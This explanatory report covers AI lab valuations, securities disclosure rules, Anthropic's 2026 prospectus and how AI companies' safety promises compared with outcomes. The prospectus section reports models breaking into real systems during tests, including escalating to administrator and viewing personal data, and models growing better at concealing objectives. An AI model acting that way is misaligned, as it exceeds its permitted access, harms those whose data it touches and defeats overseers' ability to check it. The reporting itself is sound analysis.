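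Peterson also calculated what investors would have to believe for these prices to make sense. With a discount rate of 15% and a quarter of revenue eventually becoming spare cash, OpenAI would need yearly revenue of about $1.3 trillion in ten years, and Anthropic about $1.5 trillion. With a 10% discount rate and 40% of revenue becoming cash, the figures drop to $347 billion and $386 billion. In the first calculation, about three-quarters of each company's value comes from cash earned after the tenth year. Like the buyers of quantum shares, these investors are paying mostly for earnings in the distant future, and they get some of their information about that future from the people raising money from them.

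Secondary sales, in which employees and early investors sell existing shares to new buyers, can provide prices between funding rounds. The company often decides who may sell and who may buy, and sellers may want cash for personal reasons, such as buying a house. A low price can therefore mean that buyers have lost confidence or only that many sellers were in a hurry. A high price may come from a few eager buyers who had no other way to invest.

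Before Anthropic listed, some cryptocurrency exchanges also offered futures on Anthropic and OpenAI, contracts whose value depends on the company's later share price. In the days around the release of Kimi K3, the Anthropic futures fell 1.8% and the OpenAI futures fell 5.0%, according to Taboga. Because these prices change all day, like those of listed shares, they are better suited than funding rounds to judging a single event. But few people trade the contracts, and Taboga warns against comparing them directly with ordinary shares.

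The last indicator is the share price of a lab's partners, suppliers and investors. Fortune (2025) reported that SoftBank's shares fell 9.2% on 20 August 2025, the day after the fall that some people blamed on Altman's bubble remark. Oracle, which has tied much of its growth to OpenAI, also saw its shares fall sharply in late 2025, amid doubts that Friar's "backstop" remark had added to.

A partner's share price works best as an indicator of investors' trust in a lab when the lab makes up a large part of the partner's prospects. Amazon owns stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI, Alphabet owns one in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI, but all three have huge businesses of their own. If a stake in a lab made up 5% of a partner's value and the lab lost a fifth of its value overnight, the partner's shares should fall by 1%. That is well within normal daily movement, so a steady share price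 at Microsoft or Amazon is poor evidence that investors still trust the lab.

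## What a company must tell investors when it sells shares

A company may have to compensate investors for an exaggeration in its prospectus, even if nobody meant to mislead them, while a chief executive who makes the same exaggeration on a podcast usually risks only embarrassment. The US rules come mainly from the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces both, and investors can also sue.

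### Limits on publicity around an offering

Under Section 5 of the 1933 Act, a company may not offer shares to the public until it has filed a registration statement, such as an S-1, and may not sell them until that statement takes effect. The SEC interprets "offer" broadly, so publicity that stirs up interest in the shares can count as an offer even if it never mentions a sale. Lawyers call a breach "gun-jumping", and buyers can demand their money back for a year afterwards.

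Rule 135 lets a company announce a planned offering if it keeps to a short list of facts. In its June 2026 notice, Anthropic cited the rule and disclosed that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, but did not give a price or number of shares. When it filed publicly on 26 October, Anthropic (2026) added the exchange, the share symbol and the banks that would supply copies of the prospectus. Neither notice mentions growth or the company's mission.

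Leaders can still speak publicly. Other rules exempt ordinary factual information for customers, and statements that do not mention the offering and are made more than 30 days before filing. An essay on AI safety is therefore much less risky than an interview about how fast sales are growing. In 2004, *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders just before the company's IPO. Google added the whole interview to its prospectus and warned that it might have to buy shares back if a court found a violation.

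### Liability for the prospectus

Section 11 of the 1933 Act lets investors sue if a registration statement contained a false statement of material fact when it took effect, or left out a material fact it needed. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Investors do not have to prove that anyone lied. They can sue the company, its directors, the executives who signed and the banks that sold the shares. Directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company cannot.

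The law limits how much investors can recover. For someone who still holds the shares, the basic formula is:

damages per share = the lower of the price paid and the offer price − the share's value when the lawsuit begins

Suppose, hypothetically, that a court found a serious error in Anthropic's prospectus. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and public trading opened at $111.50. Someone who bought at the opening price and sued when the shares were worth $73.85 would have lost $37.65 a share but could recover at most $9.15. If the shares were worth more than $83 when the buyer sued, the buyer would recover nothing. The company could reduce the damages by proving that something other than the error caused part of the fall. Both sides would probably hire economists to run event studies.

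The law protects opinions more than statements of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong, but it can still mislead investors if the company leaves out facts that undercut it. If a lab wrote "we believe our safeguards are effective" while its own tests showed otherwise, investors could have grounds to sue.

### Fraud, vague optimism and forecasts

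Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main fraud rule, applies to statements made anywhere, including on social media. It also covers private companies, so OpenAI's investors could sue under it if executives deceived them in a funding round. But investors must prove much more than under Section 11. They must show that a statement of material fact was false or misleading, that the defendant intended to deceive or was at least reckless, that they relied on the statement, and that it caused them a loss.

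In August 2018, Elon Musk posted that he was considering taking Tesla private at $420 a share and added, "Funding secured." The SEC sued, and Musk and Tesla settled for $20 million each. Investors also sued. The judge in their case ruled before the trial that the post was false and reckless, but in February 2023 a jury found Musk and Tesla not liable.

A company that stays silent about a subject does not usually violate Rule 10b-5. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie* (2024) that a pure omission does not violate the part of the rule that covers misleading statements, although a half-truth can. A leader who never discusses safety tests therefore risks less under this rule than one who mentions only the tests that went well.

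Courts also dismiss many legal claims over vague optimism, which lawyers call puffery, because they assume that no reasonable investor relies on it. In 2009 a federal appeals court ruled that JPMorgan Chase's statements that it "set the standard" for integrity were puffery. Courts would probably treat a lab's promise that it "takes safety seriously" the same way, whereas a statement that it tested every model for a named danger before release can be proved false. This gives leaders an incentive to make vague statements, which are the least useful to listeners.

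Since 1995, a safe harbor has protected companies from private lawsuits over forecasts and other forward-looking statements if the statements are labeled as forward-looking and come with meaningful warnings. It also protects a forecast if the investors suing cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. A statement like Musk's prediction on SpaceX's first earnings call that its satellites may carry most of the world's internet traffic can qualify.

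The safe harbor does not cover initial public offerings, so it did not protect the forecasts in Anthropic's prospectus. Courts have developed a similar doctrine, called "bespeaks caution", under which specific warnings can keep a forecast from being misleading. That doctrine does apply to initial public offerings, which gives companies a strong reason to fill a prospectus with detailed warnings. Neither protection covers false statements about the present.

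### False claims about AI and the FTC's inquiries

Regulators use the term "AI washing" for false claims about using AI. In March 2024 the SEC penalised Delphia, a Toronto investment adviser that had told clients its AI used their data to pick investments. The SEC found that Delphia had never built that capability. Delphia paid $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings. The case was simple because the SEC only had to establish whether the capability existed. Proving that a working model is less safe than its maker claims would be far harder.

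The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers. Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, it can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them, even if the company didn't mean to deceive them. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can impose an order and seek fines if the company violates that order.

In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).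 The inquiry does not establish that anyone broke the law, but it shows that safety promises to customers can create legal risk even for OpenAI, which has not sold shares to the public.

| Rule | Main target | Is proof of intent necessary? | Does it reach private companies? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Section 11 | The registration statement, including the prospectus | No | Only once they register shares for sale |
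| Rule 10b-5 | Any statement connected with buying or selling securities | Yes, or recklessness | Yes |
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | Claims made to customers | No | Yes |

DeepSeek does not sell shares or bonds to the US public, so the first of these rules does not apply to Liang's remarks. The second would matter only if he raised money from US investors.

### What Anthropic disclosed

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the SEC has not checked the document's accuracy and that claiming otherwise is a crime. The risk factors start on page 26. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts their length at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing.

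Anthropic's warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is more guarded than the headlines it produced. In the full sentence, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic attributes the concern to people inside and outside the company and links the danger to advanced systems without proper safeguards. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* had included a blunter mock risk factor, which offered "no guarantee" that the company's products would not bring about the collapse of civilization.

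Other passages are more specific and probably more useful to an investor:

- Four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, and then viewed an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own.
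- Its models write a growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could corrupt that work.
- Models are getting better at concealing their objectives, so Anthropic's ability to measure how well it has aligned them "may decline as a result".
- A disaster could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover.
- Capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

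Mills saw in the last of these a conflict between Anthropic's safety commitments and its need to build the best models.

In the filing, Anthropic also acknowledges past failures, saying that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Companies have learned to disclose past failures this way because a warning that something could happen may mislead investors if it already has. Facebook, now Meta, warned investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue over that wording, and the Supreme Court later dismissed Facebook's appeal without deciding the question.

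Anthropic tells investors in its IPO filing that "statements by our executives have attracted, and may continue to attract" criticism from powerful politicians (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). It lists possible consequences such as investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or visa decisions. The filing does not name Donald Trump, who had mocked Amodei in September as a "perfect little angel". Anthropic also says it expects to keep speaking out on AI policy.

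Nolan pointed out that the risk factors also include Amodei's reputation. Many companies warn that they depend on a few key people, but Anthropic's position is unusual because some of the statements that make Amodei valuable to the brand also create political risk. Investors who bought the shares therefore had written notice that he would probably continue to cause such problems.

A company can amend an S-1 until it takes effect. Some critics accused Anthropic of hiding its third-quarter results, which were missing from the first version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought 26 days was too short to prepare full accounts and predicted that they would appear in the next amendment. That amendment did include them. It reported revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, and added new text on AI safety, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m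 Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

### Why one warning can serve several purposes

The disclosure that Anthropic's models have broken into real systems helps investors judge the company's future costs, such as lawsuits and lost customers. It also protects Anthropic, because buyers could hardly complain later that the company hid the problem. The disclosure fits Anthropic's image as the lab that is honest about danger, and leaving the warnings out would have looked strange after years of Amodei's essays and interviews.

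A warning that protects a company from shareholder lawsuits may make it easier for other people to sue. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". If Claude helped someone cause a disaster, the victims' lawyers could use the prospectus to show that Anthropic had foreseen it.

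The tone that suits a company's image can also differ from the tone that protects it legally. Mills thought the filing "unusually candid", but Mowshowitz read it as an attempt to sound like a normal company. He complained that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it plays down both the danger and how much it would give up for safety. Both readings are fair, since the filing is extraordinary for a prospectus but rather mild compared with Amodei's own writing.

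The specific incidents are better evidence of candour than the general warning about humanity. Any AI company can copy a sentence about existential risk with no downside, but a model's break-in is an embarrassing fact about this company. Securities law may have left Anthropic little choice but to disclose it, though. A long document can also disclose more while making important facts harder to find. Individual investors traded about $772 million of the shares on the first day, and presumably few of them had read all 69,800 words.

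### Risks to everyone else

Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects that Anthropic counts harms only if they might become costs to the company. He writes that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising. He wants Anthropic to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" on the harms to everyone else.

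A prospectus is meant to inform investors, so it is a little unfair to fault it for that. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh the interests of the people its conduct affects, and Delaware law requires it to report periodically on how it has served them. Chakravorti argues that its disclosures on this describe effort more than results. His examples are weaker than this argument. They come from a register of 103 AI risks that he created with Oxfam, and include Dutch residents wrongly flagged by a fraud algorithm and a Kenyan worker who labelled toxic content. These cases show that AI can hurt people who never chose to use it, but they aren't evidence that Anthropic concealed harm it caused. The Dutch scandal began before Anthropic existed, and the Kenyan case concerned work for OpenAI.

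Most large companies disclose far less than Anthropic does. For *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and another 100 chosen at random from the next 900. They used a language model to find passages about 24 types of AI risk, and people checked every classification. None of the risks were acknowledged by 32% of the top 100 companies and an estimated 62% of the top 1,000.

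The 13 general-purpose AI developers in the top 100, which include Alphabet and Meta, acknowledged about eight risks each on average and tended to choose familiar ones. Eleven mentioned discrimination, but only two mentioned misalignment. None of the top 100 companies acknowledged that AI could concentrate power or that competition could push developers to release unsafe systems, although a panel of 272 experts had rated both among the most severe risks.

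The sample excluded companies that were unlisted in December 2025, so it covered neither Anthropic nor OpenAI. Anthropic would do well by the same measure, because its prospectus discusses misalignment and warns that AI could concentrate power and wealth. But a company can acknowledge a risk without doing anything about it. Disclosure may still change behaviour. Saeri and colleagues cite research which found that listed companies in Britain cut their carbon emissions by about 8% compared with European peers after they were required to report them.

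### Anthropic's share price after listing

Reports of Anthropic's value differ partly because they count different shares. Market capitalization normally counts only existing shares, while a fully diluted valuation also includes shares that staff and others have the right to receive later. On 20 November, Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) put the company's value at $1.6 trillion fully diluted and $1.2 trillion on existing shares, at a price of $87.28 per share. These values imply roughly 18.3 billion and 13.7 billion shares, and the table applies those counts to the other prices.

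| Date (2026) | Price | Fully diluted value | Value of existing shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offer price | $83.00 | $1.5 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| 19 November, highest price | $115.10 | $2.1 trillion | $1.6 trillion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $1.8 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| 20 November, during trading | $87.28 | $1.6 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| 24 November, early trading | $82.78 | $1.5 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
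| Lowest price that week | $73.85 | $1.4 trillion | $1.0 trillion |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $2.0 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | $2.2 trillion | $1.7 trillion |
| 4 December, 9:47 am | $114.44 | $2.1 trillion | $1.6 trillion |

The widely reported value of $1.5 trillion at the offer price and the first-day peak of more than $2 trillion therefore both appear to be fully diluted. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading*, calls the peak figure market capitalization.

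The evidence does not support blaming the fall from $115.10 to $73.85 on something Amodei or another executive said. Investors were selling technology shares in general. On 20 November, when Anthropic was down about 10%, Nvidia lost about 6%, and AMD and Marvell lost more than 8% each. Investors were worried about whether AI spending would pay off, political obstacles to data centres and turmoil in Nvidia's leadership. By 24 November the sell-off had pushed the S&P 500 into a correction, usually defined as a fall of at least 10% from its peak.

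Some of the weakness was specific to Anthropic. *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's stock missed a rally in AI shares on Monday 23 November, after Nvidia brought Huang back as chief executive. The next day it fell below the offer price. The article also reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei each sold more than $280 million of stock in the offering, which some investors may have disliked. But new listings often lose their early gains. SpaceX fell below its offer price in about a month, and Facebook did so on its second day.

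An event study can't settle the matter, because there was no earlier trading to estimate a normal return from, and 4 December was only Anthropic's eleventh trading day.

The recovery is just as hard to attribute to what anyone said. On 30 November the shares rose 15.9% while the Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). Even if Anthropic's shares normally moved three times as much as the index, the market's gain would leave more than 11 percentage points of the rise unexplained. The index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares whatever Anthropic's executives had said. One analytics firm estimated that index funds could buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year.

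AiSeek's *Anthropic Set to Join the Nasdaq-100 on Dec. 21* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose another 8% on Thursday 3 December. Late that day, Nasdaq announced that Anthropic would join its main technology index, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). This was good news for shareholders because index funds would have to buy more of the shares. The next morning the shares reached a record $124.17, but by 9:47 they were 5.45% below Thursday's close, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026).

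## Promises and predictions compared with what happened

If a leader attaches a date to a claim about the future, outsiders can check it once that date has passed. Past claims show how often the leader was right and whether the mistakes tended to favour the company, which helps outsiders judge new claims. A chief executive who expects to face the same investors and officials for another ten years also has a reason to protect this record by being careful, even when a false claim carries no direct penalty.

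### Why broken promises do more damage

A promise differs from a forecast because it commits the speaker to do something. In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's terms, a missed forecast mostly counts against a leader's ability and a broken promise against their integrity. In 1979, the psychologists Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer offered an explanation for why a broken promise is harder to recover from. People know that skilled performers have bad days, so they don't take one failure as proof of a lack of skill. But they don't expect honest people to cheat, so they treat a single dishonest act as strong evidence of dishonesty.

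A broken promise is stronger evidence that a company is unreliable than a missed forecast is, because honest experts also misjudge the future. In an example with invented numbers, a listener thinks a company is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, and reliable companies keep 90% of their promises while unreliable ones keep 50%. After one broken promise, the listener's belief that the company is reliable falls from 50% to about 17%, and it takes three kept promises to bring it back above 50%. If reliable forecasters miss 40% of the time and unreliable ones 60%, one missed forecast lowers the belief from 50% to only 40%.

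The distinction between broken promises and failed predictions is not always clear. A company may break a promise because a supplier failed to deliver, and a leader may start to look dishonest if their forecasts always err in the direction that helps raise money.

### Amodei on code and Musk on intelligence

On 10 March 2025, Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. That put the 90% deadline between June and September 2025.

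Amodei did not say whose code he meant. The forecast was wrong about software in general. In April 2025 the chief executives of Microsoft and Google said AI was writing roughly 30% of the code at their own companies, and few businesses were using the tools more heavily. That October, Amodei defended the forecast, saying it had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. This was a much narrower claim than most listeners had understood him to be making.

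*Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (Benzinga, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems. That could mean 75% or 95%, so it still doesn't settle whether Amodei was right about his own company. He was right about the direction but too early for the industry as a whole, though he was more accurate than the people who dismissed his forecast as absurd.

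Musk wrote on X in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human "next year", meaning by the end of 2025. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said this might happen by the end of 2026 and would happen no later than 2027. He presented this as a new forecast rather than a correction, but it implies that the old one had failed. Nobody can check either forecast precisely because he did not name a test for "smarter".

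Both men expected things to happen sooner than they did, and both run companies that benefit when investors expect rapid progress. Two forecasts are too few to show a pattern, but Musk has a longer record. In 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he predicted a million robotaxis by 2020. Neither happened on time. Listeners have good reason to add a few years to his dates, but not to assume that his predictions will never come true.

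### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this work over the next four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year into that period, after both leaders had resigned.

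*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites people familiar with the team's work who said it never received the computing power OpenAI had promised. Quartz added that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that the company did not immediately respond to questions. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* later put the team's share at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

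In 2024, OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its other research groups. This explains the reorganisation but not the missing chips. Altman publicly agreed with Leike that the company had "a lot more to do". According to Tech Brew, he said in the *New Yorker* article that his outlook was out of step with much of traditional AI safety.

OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" in July 2023, an amount that would become a smaller share of its total as it acquired more. If it had 100 units then and 500 a year later, the promise would be worth 20 units, or 4% of the later total. A team with 4% could then have received everything promised, though most readers would have expected far more. A share of 1–2%, however, would be only 5 to 10 units, less than the 20 promised. OpenAI could also have planned to provide most of the power in later years, but disbanding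 the team made that defence hard to use.

This is the clearest broken promise among these cases because OpenAI fully controlled the outcome. Most of the evidence comes from unnamed insiders, who may have had grievances, but OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing one number.

### Late safety documents at Google and xAI

In July 2023, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and three other companies promised the White House that they would publish reports with safety test results for all significant new models. On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its strongest model at the time, without such a report. It published a short one about three weeks later. Google said that the March release was experimental and that it publishes these documents when a model becomes generally available.

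In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking a similar commitment it had made at a 2024 international summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The White House promise set no deadline, so Google could argue that it had not missed one. But members of the public were already using the experimental version, and a safety report is most useful before people rely on a model.

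xAI did set a deadline. On 10 February 2025 it published an eight-page draft of its safety framework and undertook to finish it within three months. It missed that date without acknowledging it on its official channels. It released Grok 4 in July and published the finished framework on 20 August, more than three months late.

These delays hurt either company's record less than the 20% promise hurt OpenAI's, because the documents eventually appeared. Google at least explained its delay, though the explanation depends on a distinction between "experimental" and "available" that users had little reason to notice.

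### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to what its models can do. The company promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to make them safe. The policy made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, but not for ordinary competition.

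Anthropic has since loosened the policy more than once. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security tier, it narrowed that tier's requirements to exclude theft by some employees with access to the systems that handle its models. In February 2026, it replaced its promise to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on.

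The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic as writing of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". As Mowshowitz read the prospectus, the only part of Amodei's proposed slowdown that Anthropic will carry out alone is letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

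Anthropic changed its rule openly, which is more honest than quietly ignoring it, but the effect on anyone who had relied on the 2023 promise is much the same. Three days after the February change took effect, the company lost its Pentagon contract because it would not give up two other limits. Evidently some of its principles were not negotiable, but outsiders could not have known in advance which ones.

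### How Anthropic described its own acceleration

The policy also has a threshold for AI speeding up AI research, which matters because each model might then help build its successor faster than people can check it. Anthropic revised the threshold in the version that took effect in July 2026. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), for the threshold to be reached, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's contribution must plausibly explain that pace. Zinner adds that the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

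The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, stated that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the private version as well. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic had also written privately that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

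METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, meaning that a year of work brings as much progress as 1.97 years would have brought before. "Less than a factor of 2" was therefore accurate, but it would also have been accurate for a factor of 1.2. METR judged that the public version understated the acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, and does not accuse it of hiding a dangerous model. The review finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that it hadn't. Anthropic's fault was letting readers believe that the threshold was further away than the company thought.

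METR (2026) had already found in May that the evidence in Anthropic's February report was inadequate. The report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. METR agreed with this conclusion, but because of other evidence. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

After August, Anthropic's descriptions changed quickly. The first version of its prospectus, on 26 October, warned that the company might not notice a significant acceleration until after the fact. A week later, Anthropic amended the prospectus to add that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced in another amendment that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate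 announcement in Anthropic's newsroom. The legal risk of a misleading prospectus may have made the company's lawyers more careful than the people who wrote the August report, although the evidence had also grown by then.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR published its criticism of the August report alongside a larger study of how fast Anthropic was progressing in October. Its staff spent eleven weeks on the study, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

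Readers can check only part of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR's evaluators found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. The main public evidence is a combined score from many benchmarks, which has risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, though this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the scores.

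Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and added that the details were commercially sensitive. Both reasons are plausible, since a record of what speeds up research would be very useful to a rival. But Anthropic chose what to remove, and the public can't tell whether the redactions also spared it embarrassment. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

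Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted the redactions as necessary for the report to be released at all, but wanted Congress to demand the full version. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study or see the unredacted report, thought the public evidence was enough to conclude that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. She published this conclusion four days before Anthropic announced that it had done so.

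Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. The check would have measured something close to the share of computing power that OpenAI promised to safety in 2023, which outsiders could never verify. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, but it gave up a chance to show that its own record was better.

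METR has its own ties to Anthropic. It took no payment but received free use of the company's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of a separate review in October, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic redacted nothing from that review, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

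Companies that disclose more will also look worse on a list of failures. Anthropic's August report revealed that filters meant to stop Claude helping anyone make biological weapons had not covered contractors' conversations for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This was a serious lapse in a safeguard Anthropic had advertised, and it became public because Anthropic reported it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought moderately better of the company after reading the document, provided that Anthropic had not left out the worst. By contrast, insiders made the shortfall at OpenAI public. A fair comparison of the companies has to take into account how each failure came to light.

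### Should companies be free to revise their commitments?

There are good reasons to let a company change its mind. In 2023 Anthropic was writing rules for future models, based on tests that didn't exist yet, so some of those rules were bound to demand useless precautions or miss real dangers. Even after eleven weeks inside the company, METR could not say with confidence whether progress had sped up by a factor of 1.3 or 3, so a strict rule that took effect at exactly 2 might apply by accident. Kaplan also argues, with some force, that if one careful lab stops and several careless ones continue, the careless ones will build the most powerful systems.

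But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise, so competition was not new in February 2026. The promise mattered to outsiders because pausing would be hard when the time came. If sincere and insincere companies both keep a promise while it is easy and rewrite it when it becomes hard, listeners learn nothing about a company's sincerity from seeing the promise kept in the easy period. In the earlier example, each kept promise raised the listener's confidence because reliable companies kept more of them. Here both kinds of company would keep the same number, so the listener's belief would stay at 50%.

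A revision is more convincing if the company said beforehand what would justify it and made the change well before the old rule applied. By this standard, Anthropic's decision to narrow its security rules a week before releasing Opus 4 looks bad, even if the original rule was impractical. OpenAI did better on the first point in April 2025, when it wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This at least warned the public, though the exception made OpenAI's commitment weaker from the start.

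What replaces the old promise also matters. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced a commitment about its conduct with new ones about disclosure, including regular risk reports with outside review. METR could criticise the August report only because that system existed. The change may be an improvement for outsiders trying to learn what is happening inside the company, but it is a clear loss for anyone who wanted Anthropic to stop at a certain point.

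### What makes a promise testable

Outsiders can test a promise if it has a measurable threshold, a date or triggering event, and someone outside the company who can check it. A consequence for breaking the promise gives the company a reason to keep it, and can make the promise evidence that the company intends to do so. None of the statements covered here had all four features.

| Statement | Measurable threshold | Date or trigger | Outside checker | Formal cost for breach |
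| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: 20% of computing power | Yes, but from an unclear base | Within four years | None | None |
| Amodei: 90% of code | Yes, but he did not say whose code | Three to six months | No agreed measure | None |
| Musk: AI smarter than any human | No | End of 2025 | None | None |
| Google: reports on significant models | Loosely | Each release, with no deadline | Anyone | None |
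| xAI: finished safety framework | Yes, publication | 10 May 2025 | Anyone | None |
| Anthropic: pause if safety lags | Partly, by its own tests | When capability outruns safety | None with power to enforce it | None |
| Anthropic: research acceleration | Yes, a factor of two | When observed or expected | METR, subject to redaction | None |

OpenAI could have promised to give its alignment team at least 20% of the company's computing time each quarter, on its newest chips, starting in January 2024. It could also have had an auditor publish each quarter's share within 30 days, and agreed to give any shortfall to university researchers. With those terms, there would have been little dispute in May 2024 about whether OpenAI had kept its promise.

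An outside checker needs access to the quantity it is checking and the right to publish what it finds. The METR study partly met these conditions. Anthropic could remove evidence, but METR could report the removal and whether the missing material mattered to its conclusions. If METR had lacked that right, readers would not have known how much they were taking on trust.

A consequence that burdens the company is the hardest part to arrange, because few companies volunteer for one. Anthropic does not have to pause if it crosses its acceleration threshold. It plans to record critical development work, study security and test its models' alignment more thoroughly. In November it was still "evaluating the implications".

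California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release. Google's three-week delay would be harder to defend under this law. The penalty is modest, at most $1 million per violation, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. A company may still rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

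## Whether and how to answer criticism

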